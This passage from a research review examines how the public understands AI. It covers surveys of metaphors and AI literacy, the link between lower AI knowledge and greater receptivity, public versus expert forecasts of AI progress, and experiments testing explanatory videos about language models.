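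Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database will trust it too much. That is plausible, but Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Even if all of them believed that chatbots use a database, they would make up less than half of the 45% who believe it. So most people with this belief apparently don't trust chatbots much. They may have seen chatbots make mistakes, or they may not trust databases.

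### Tools, brains and search engines

Open questions avoid the guessing problem because respondents have no list of answers to pick from. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through the survey platform Prolific in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They discarded 276 replies that looked written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20.

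The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Others included a library (5%), a genie (4%), a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%). Search engines and libraries, the two closest to looking things up, together made up only 14%. This is consistent with the 45% in the Searchlight survey, because a person who calls AI a tool may also think it contains a database. But it suggests that many people choose the database answer more because it is offered to them than because they already pictured AI that way.

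Over the period, people compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to teachers, friends and assistants. To measure the change, the researchers used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". By this test, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34%.

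They also scored the metaphors for warmth and competence by comparing them with lists of words, and reported that warmth rose by 41% while competence fell by 8%. These scores are rough. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm. A reply that AI is a computer predicting the next word without understanding also scored as warm, but low in competence. That reply is close to the answer the Searchlight survey marked as correct.

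The metaphors people chose for AI correlated somewhat with their attitudes to it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the metaphors cause these differences in trust. People's attitudes could easily shape their metaphors instead, since someone angry about AI companies using artists' work will probably think of a thief.

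### Tests and self-ratings

Self-ratings of AI literacy can give very different results from tests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The self-ratings were statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". The test put multiple-choice questions in practical settings, for example asking for which classroom task a teacher should choose a high "temperature", the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. (The answer was brainstorming designs for game characters.)

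The correlations between the teachers' self-ratings and their test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The self-ratings therefore explained at most about 6% of the variation in scores. A group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly on everything but scored relatively low. When the researchers analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found a group who overrated themselves only among those with training. This fits the idea that explanations can raise confidence faster than knowledge, but teachers who already felt confident may have been more likely to sign up for courses.

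The link between AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI can be positive or negative depending on the measures used. In *MAILS* (2023), which developed a self-rating questionnaire, people who rated their AI literacy higher also had more positive attitudes to AI. But the next group of studies found that people who do better on tests of AI knowledge are often less keen to use AI.

Large polls mostly measure awareness and confidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About half used chatbots, and roughly five in six of those users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them. Confidence in using chatbots doesn't show whether they could answer the Searchlight questions.

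Answers also depend on what people count as AI. Pew found that 36% of adults think they interact with AI at least several times a day, but in a YouGov survey two months later, only 18% said they used it daily. The people Seymour and colleagues interviewed were sure that Copilot was AI, but tended to attribute TikTok's recommendations to an "algorithm", which they considered something different.

### People who know less are often keener to use AI

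The most thorough work on how tested knowledge of AI relates to attitudes toward it comes from the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They first asked 301 people online what they expected, and 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

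The researchers first compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of each country's AI "talent", which combines job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured attitudes with a 2021 poll by the research company Ipsos, which asked whether people agreed with four statements, such as that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. People in countries with more talent were less favourable towards AI. According to the paper, agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or three to four points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. However, the index counts specialists, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary person in each country knows.

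One of the four statements was that AI products would "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years. The same pattern held for this statement alone, with people in countries with more AI talent less likely to agree. The five years end in late 2026, so this is one of the few public expectations about AI that researchers could now check, by asking people in the same countries whether AI products have profoundly changed their daily lives.

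Researchers tested individuals in the other six studies. One test has 25 questions on where companies use AI, technical concepts, good practice and regulation. The researchers cut it down from 47 questions with advice from programmers and data scientists. To write another test, of 17 questions, researchers gave the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT a published list of 17 AI competencies, asked for a question on each, and chose between the results. Only part of each test covers how a language model produces text.

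| Study | People | Test | What the researchers measured | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | 25 questions | Likely use of a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 | 17 questions | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
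| 5 | 1,000 | 17 questions | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 | 17 questions | The same preference, on tasks that seem to need human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | (same sample) | 17 questions | The same preference, on other tasks (1–7) | +0.08 |

The effects are modest. In Study 4, ten more correct answers were associated with a preference one point lower on a seven-point scale, and in Study 5 with a score 0.4 points lower. But the link appeared with both tests, among students and other adults, and across several measures of willingness to use AI.

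In Study 5, Tully and colleagues found that people who scored lower on AI knowledge were more favourable to using AI, even though they rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane, and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. This counts against the explanation that they favour AI because they overestimate its abilities. The link between low scores and favourable attitudes grew stronger once the researchers controlled for perceived capability and fear. In a follow-up to Study 6, they asked other people about that study's 26 tasks. Those with lower scores again did not think AI more capable, and they thought its use less ethical.

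In Study 5, better-informed people thought AI could do more than less-informed people did. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that understanding the methods will make people less impressed by what AI can do. If explanations have the same effect, they may make people less eager to use AI while raising their opinion of its abilities.

### The magic explanation

Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When a program judges whether a joke is funny, someone who knows little about AI may think it has a sense of humour and be awed. Someone who knows more can see how a program without a sense of humour might find patterns in jokes. Weizenbaum predicted much the same in 1966.

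To test this, the researchers asked people in Study 4 how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower test scores agreed more, and those who agreed more were keener for AI to do the tasks. However, seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point change per correct answer, so most of the link in that study had another source. In Study 5, which also measured awe, seeing AI as magical and therefore feeling awe accounted for 0.02 to 0.05 points, enough to cover the whole change of 0.04.

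Study 7 gives stronger support, because the researchers assigned people to different kinds of task. They used ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. In journalism, for instance, one group considered AI writing an opinion piece, which seems to need beliefs and feelings, and the other considered AI checking facts and sources. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks like the opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks like fact-checking. In Study 6, too, the gap between people with low and high scores was smaller on tasks that seemed objective.

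That reversal is hard to explain if people who know less simply like technology more. It fits the magic explanation, but also a simpler one, that people who know more about AI have better-informed views about which jobs suit AI. Study 7 varied the tasks but not what people knew, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Other reasons for the link

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3, the only one that asked about people's past use of AI. Tully and colleagues had averaged people's use of five kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Inouzhe Valdes confirmed the overall link between higher test scores and less use, but found that it came mainly from the four kinds other than writing assistants. After adjusting for age,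 income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy, the estimated chance of never having used a writing assistant was 27% among people with very low test scores and 35% among those with very high ones. For the other tools, it rose from 50% to 82%.

The link for writing assistants was clearer with the original paper's controls, so it may well exist. But the evidence from actual use is weak for the tool most people now think of as AI.

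Careless answering could produce some of this pattern. For each of the four less common kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of people had never used it, so anyone who clicked at random would appear to use these tools more than average and would also do badly on the test. Random clicking would distort the question about writing assistants less, because people's real answers covered the whole scale. Tully and colleagues screened people for attention, but in Study 3 they did this only at the beginning, which would not catch someone who stopped reading halfway through.

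Education, age and experience may also affect what people know and how they feel. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, finds that younger people, men and people with more education tend to be more positive about AI, as do people familiar with a particular use of it. If education makes people both better informed and more positive, it could hide a tendency for knowledge itself to make them warier. Unlike the review, Cheng and colleagues found that older people trusted AI more, perhaps because older people who take paid surveys online are unusually comfortable with technology.

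Tully and colleagues allowed for some of this. In Study 3, AI test scores correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge, but the link with AI use remained after they controlled for general knowledge, gender, readiness to adopt technology and desire for autonomy. But researchers can only control for what they measure. A professional copywriter might know a lot about chatbots because they threaten her job, and prefer human writers for the same reason. Someone who already dislikes AI might read more about it and so do better on a test.

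Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. Their data can't show this, because they compared people who already knew more about AI with people who knew less. They acknowledge that they measured literacy instead of changing it, which would take time and motivated learners, and they call for research on how teaching people about AI affects their willingness to use it.

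## Surveys of when people expect advanced AI

Surveys conflict on whether the public expects advanced AI sooner or later than experts do. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Americans' median estimates were two years until AGI and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. In another survey that year, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The typical American seemed to expect this level of AI within five years, compared with 24 years for the researchers.

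*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, that experts expect much faster progress than the public does. It covers the first three rounds of the panel (LEAP), a monthly survey the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. LEAP surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and more than a thousand members of the American public answer the same questions. A Swedish survey of 1,026 people is also hard to reconcile with the AIMS result, since many respondents expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away.

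All three results could be right, because the surveys asked different people about different events.

### Asking about AGI without defining it

The Sentience Institute deliberately did not define its terms because it wanted to know how people understood them. The median estimate for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, so many people apparently took AGI to mean something less than human-level. ChatGPT had been out for about a year, and someone who thought "general intelligence" meant a machine that can talk about anything could reasonably have said it was nearly here.

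The two years ran out in 2025, but the public's accuracy can't be judged because the survey didn't give the necessary definition. The answers do show that people in 2023 thought advanced AI was near. The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are harder to interpret. People may have expected machines to go quickly from one to the other, as Good argued in 1965, or they may have used "five years" as a round number meaning "soon".

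Forecasts can disagree even when their terms are defined. In December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032. On separate questions, they expected a weaker form of AGI in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years after the weaker form. The Sentience Institute points out that these forecasts put superintelligence four years before AGI. Each question had its own test for what counted, so readers can't rely on the names to tell which should come first.

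Specialists' answers also change with the wording. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that AI researchers gave a median date 69 years later when asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". A LEAP co-author replied that people can reasonably think the two differ. Even so, few people reading a headline about when experts expect AGI would guess that one word could change the answer so much.

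Bouchard's most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own work. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The LEAP author objected that the gap arises because very small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. That seems fair, and a question about the year of AGI probably wouldn't produce a 750,000-fold gap. But the example is a good reason not to compare surveys that asked for answers in different forms.

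In the Swedish survey, the answer "more than 20 years" covers both 2050 and 2500. The median LEAP expert in 2026 also gave a date for AGI more than 20 years away, so Swedes who chose that answer may have agreed with the experts.

### What LEAP asks

Most LEAP questions concern something measurable by a set date, and everyone gets the same background information. For example, before people estimated what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2030, they learned that the share was 0.27% at the end of 2024.

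The table gives some of the results. Most are medians, but the chance that AI will matter as much as electricity is an average.

| Forecast | Asked in | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 2025 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 2025 | 75% | 50% |
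| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 | 2025 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share in 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of electricity or cars | 2025 | 63% | 43% |
| Year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2026 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2026 | 62% | 35% |

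Murphy and colleagues compared the public's forecasts with the experts' on 68 questions from the first three rounds where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no clear difference on 9%.

"Much faster" still exaggerates the gap between the groups, because individual answers overlap so much that it would be hard to tell from a forecast alone which group a person came from. The paper measures the overlap with Cliff's δ, which is P(*E* > *G*) − P(*G* > *E*), where *E* is the forecast of a randomly chosen expert and *G* that of a randomly chosen member of the public. Across these forecasts, δ was 0.16. Without ties, the expert would predict faster progress in 58 of every 100 such pairs and the member of the public in 42.

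The public sample is also unusual because many of its members had been keen participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, which can correct for age or education but not for how much people enjoy forecasting studies. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explained the gap by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

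LEAP is much better evidence than AIMS for comparing the public's expectations with experts', because both groups answered the same questions. But people who have just read that self-driving taxis provide 0.27% of trips may well forecast a smaller number than they would have without that figure. LEAP therefore measures what people forecast after a short briefing they wouldn't get in everyday life, whereas AIMS respondents answer based on what the words in the question bring to mind.

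### A forecast about other forecasters

One LEAP result from 2025 seemed to show that the public expected more AI progress than experts did. The first round described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and run a company as well as a very good chief executive. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, while the average member of the public gave it 26%.

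LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The answer is a predicted share of votes, not the chance that the scenario will happen. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree with each other whether or not it has, so a sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, even for someone who thinks an eruption has a 50% chance.

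The pseudonymous writer titotal works through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. This is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it does. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, even though she would still think rapid progress had a 20% chance.

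Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and the question took up three and a half pages. Many probably just estimated how likely each scenario was. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question, and members of the public are unlikely to have done better.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question, arguing that votes can be counted, while a direct forecast couldn't be scored because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts that the error affects only one of 18 questions, but thinks LEAP should also have asked people directly how likely each scenario was, which would have added one question and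 given readers the information they most wanted.

After the correction, the gap between 26% and 23% provides almost no evidence on whether the public expects faster progress than experts do. At most, it shows that the public expects slightly more experts to vote for "rapid".

Bouchard had also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that people could not choose a future in which AI hardly improved. The LEAP author replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as "best matching", and that some panelists thought it had already arrived. Part of Bouchard's objection is now weaker, because the slow scenario said that AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, and that was out of date in mathematics by 2026. The household robots are a better example of a demanding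 assumption.

### The 2026 forecasts

In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked directly about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The question again relies on the panel's opinion, but this time respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

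In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Experts who assumed it would happen gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. If the chance rises steadily between the published dates, it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

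Both dates are much later than those company leaders give, which mostly fall between 2026 and 2029. Some of the difference comes from the definition. A system that outperformed most professionals in most office jobs would change the economy enormously, but it would still fail LEAP's test if it did badly in one occupation or cost six times as much as a person.

The institute's summary doesn't report when the public expects AGI, but it does give the public's forecast on a narrower question about software. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. For the longest tasks models would complete by the end of 2026, experts forecast 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters'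 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

LEAP also repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs from 5, comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wiper, to 10, comparable to the rise of humans, with electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Even among the experts, most individual forecasts moved by less than a point.

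The public also expects less harm from AI. In the ninth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. So the public's lower forecasts don't simply reflect pessimism about AI. People who expect AI to do less in general will also expect it to do less damage. A tenth round covered benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year rise in life expectancy as one possible result of rapid progress.

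### A test from mathematics

Most of these forecasts can't be checked for years, but events in 2026 have already tested one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's second round, in August and September 2025, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these Millennium Prize problems. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

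The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, reports that all three groups gave largely similar forecasts for all three dates.

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after that round closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether they can break down, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how about 10,000 AI agents found a case in which they do. Scientific American noted that this solved the problem as written, but used an outside force on the fluid, which many experts hadn't had in mind.

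Something with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but it does worsen their score. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 40% for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so he would score 0.36.

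LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute credibly reports that AI solved it or substantially helped. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, and it took more than seven for the one earlier solution. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance that the problem would count as solved by the end of 2027, whatever AI might achieve by then. If LEAP follows this rule, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the median expert's forecast of 10% will get an excellent score of 0.01, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

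Some of the low forecasts were about a committee rather than AI's ability to do the mathematics, so the published medians don't measure how soon people expected AI to do it. Many people who gave low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule in their written reasons, and Mayland suggested the rule might explain why the medians for 2030 were so far below his own.

But the written reasons show that many experts did underestimate AI. Some thought these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that language models couldn't produce. One specialist wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative mathematics at all. Another cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems, but it did so only 15 months later.

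Experts who gave higher forecasts often relied on Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was wrong about which company would solve it, but his date was off by only a couple of months. Anyone who ignored him because he had a product to sell would have made a worse forecast. His prediction doesn't show that company leaders are reliable in general. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, and one LEAP expert called Dario Amodei's prediction about how soon AI would write most code "a fantastic dud".

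Forecasters had underestimated AI progress in mathematics before. In 2022 the institute asked about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Mathematics may be an unusually hard test for cautious forecasters, because developers can train models with automatic proof checkers. Forecasts have done better on tests related to AI research, where Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate. But those forecasts were for scores on existing tests, only about a year ahead. Many of the forecasters also expected AI to advance quickly, with half predicting human-level AI by 2030. Their success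 doesn't show that a typical expert can predict when AI will do something it has never done before.

### Experts who understand AI and disagree

The people who know AI methods best disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, so explaining the methods is not enough to settle the question. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The top tenth said 95% or more, and the bottom tenth said 10% or less. A quarter of the experts also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while a quarter expected a tenth or less.

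Murphy and colleagues split the variation in forecasts into disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement made up 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts and 63% in the public's. Members of the public were therefore less unsure individually, relative to how much they disagreed with each other. That could be a sign of overconfidence, but it can't be judged until the outcomes are known.

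Technical training doesn't seem to explain which side an expert takes. The paper compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers in pairs. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a clear difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel's economists presumably know less about training language models than its computer scientists do, yet the two groups made similar predictions. The groups were fairly small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. The economists had also all agreed to spend hours forecasting AI, and most of them probably know more about it than their colleagues outside the panel.

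Experts on both sides give technical reasons. On the Millennium Prize question, optimists pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and software can check the results. One pessimist argued that reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that can be scored, and that nobody had shown how to create such problems beyond the level of human experts. Both arguments require a good understanding of training. The optimists turned out to be right, but a member of the public who had learned how reinforcement learning works could have been persuaded by either argument.

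Experts with different forecasts sometimes cite the same evidence. One wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 wouldn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another looked at almost the same three years, called the progress "qualitatively immense", and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems. They disagree about how far to extend a trend, and they couldn't learn that from an explanation of pretraining.

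Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a similar split over risk, with one camp seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other seeing it as an agent people may not be able to control. Most experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning those ideas may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to read about them. Familiarity with those ideas is different from knowing how to build a model. The survey is also better evidence of disagreement about AI's risks than about when advanced AI will arrive.

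### Too fast for whom?

Some surveys ask about the pace of AI without asking for a forecast. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said the pace was too fast and 30% said it was fine. Concern about the pace may well have grown, but the two organisations used different samples and questions, so the size of any rise is uncertain.

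People who say AI is moving "too quickly" are comparing its pace with the pace they would like. A teacher might expect AGI in 2080 and still think AI is moving too fast, because her school can't rewrite its exams every term, while a programmer might expect it in 2029 and be delighted. Later events could show that their predicted dates were wrong, but couldn't settle whether AI was moving too quickly.

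Pew's 63% is therefore not evidence that most Americans expect advanced AI soon. In LEAP, members of the public mostly predict slower progress than experts and give a major AI disaster a much lower chance. They are also less positive about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the spring of 2026, 42% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

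## Experiments that explain how language models work

Experiments can come closer than surveys to showing how learning about AI affects people. Surveys can't show this because they compare people who already know different amounts about AI. If researchers randomly choose who gets an explanation, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the explanation. Several teams have run such experiments using explanations of language models that took from a few minutes to two hours.

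### Machine, tool or companion

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch either no video or one of three videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos were each less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, similar openings and endings, and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text.

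Only the machine video explains AI methods. It uses the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." to explain how a language model predicts the next word. A mechanism called attention helps the model use clues such as "favorite" and "summer", and the model then picks one of the most probable words, perhaps "beach" or "mountains".

The explanation leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Only the companion video mentions human feedback, which it says helps models develop "the ability to show empathy and compassion". The tool video lists uses for models and gives advice on how to write requests.

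Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far current models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The machine video had no clear effect on these ratings, though it should have lowered them if Weizenbaum was right that explaining a program makes its magic crumble. People who watched no video gave an average rating of 2.44. Viewers of the companion video gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The companion video still had an effect when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned.

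Ratings for emotions already averaged only 1.75, so the machine video could hardly have reduced them. But that doesn't explain the result for thinking abilities such as reasoning and remembering, which averaged 4.60 and had plenty of room to fall. People apparently found it easy to accept both that a model works by predicting words and that it reasons to some extent.

The machine video made people like language models more. Its viewers rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who watched no video. This result runs against Tully and colleagues' warning that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. But because the comparison group watched nothing, some of the increase may have come from seeing five minutes of friendly animation about a technology that is "transforming our society", rather than from the explanation itself.

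Viewers of the machine video were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), although the video gave no advice on using one. Viewers of the tool video, which did give advice, averaged 5.39. Trust in models' outputs was highest among tool viewers (4.77) and lowest among companion viewers (4.31). Machine viewers were in between, so hearing about the mechanism didn't clearly raise or lower trust.

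Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities. Their confidence averaged 4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who watched none. The higher average includes people who had just heard that talking to a model is like talking to a friend who "truly cares about you". As with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's confidence in their knowledge is a poor measure of what they have learned. Only people who watched the machine video took a quiz on how models work, so we can't tell from the experiment how much more they knew than the others.

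### Answers that contradict themselves

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people who used chatbots no more than twice a week, and this time they also tested behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, and saw a response to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the responses, including some with right answers and some with wrong ones, contradicted themselves. For example, according to one response, people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Jamaica has completely banned diving there, and licensed companies run diving trips.

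The researchers measured how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The videos made no clear difference overall, with agreement between 74% and 77% in every group. But the machine video lowered agreement with Theta's contradictory responses to 57%, compared with 62% across all four groups.

That comparison understates the effect, because the 62% includes the machine viewers. The statistical model used odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A contradiction multiplied the odds of agreeing by e^(−1.054), or about 0.35, among people who watched no video, and by e^(−1.054 − 0.587), or about 0.19, among machine viewers. These coefficients imply that people who watched no video agreed with about 65% of the contradictory responses, and that the machine video lowered agreement by about eight percentage points. Each person saw four contradictory responses, so the video led people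 to accept about one fewer contradictory response for every three people.

The machine video may have made people read more carefully, which would explain the result better than the researchers' suggestion that it encouraged scepticism. Someone who has heard that a model picks each word from a list of likely ones has a reason to check whether the end of an answer fits its beginning. If the video had made people sceptical of everything, they should also have agreed less with the consistent responses, but they agreed with 87% of those, compared with about 84%, by the same calculation, for people who watched no video.

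Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so noticing contradictions didn't necessarily lead people to the truth. People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, perhaps because the wrong answers matched what they already believed.

Both experiments asked about five of the same thinking abilities, and the average rating fell from 5.58 in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025, even though the models were improving. The researchers suggest that ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. But the samples also differed, since in 2024 the team selected people by how much they said they knew about AI, and in 2025 by how often they used chatbots. The fall may therefore be weak evidence about the wider public.

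Some evidence suggests that direct experience can lower these ratings. Companion viewers who rated the models before using Theta's responses gave thinking abilities 5.83, and those who rated them afterward gave 5.41. Tool viewers showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. But Theta was designed to be wrong half the time, and a better system might have raised the ratings.

### Playing the part of a model

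The machine video covers only next-word prediction. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller explanation, an interactive tutorial of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. Learners play a language model in training. They first choose the next token in a piece of text, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally pick which of two acceptable replies a scoring model would rate higher. A display shows their error or reward changing after each choice.

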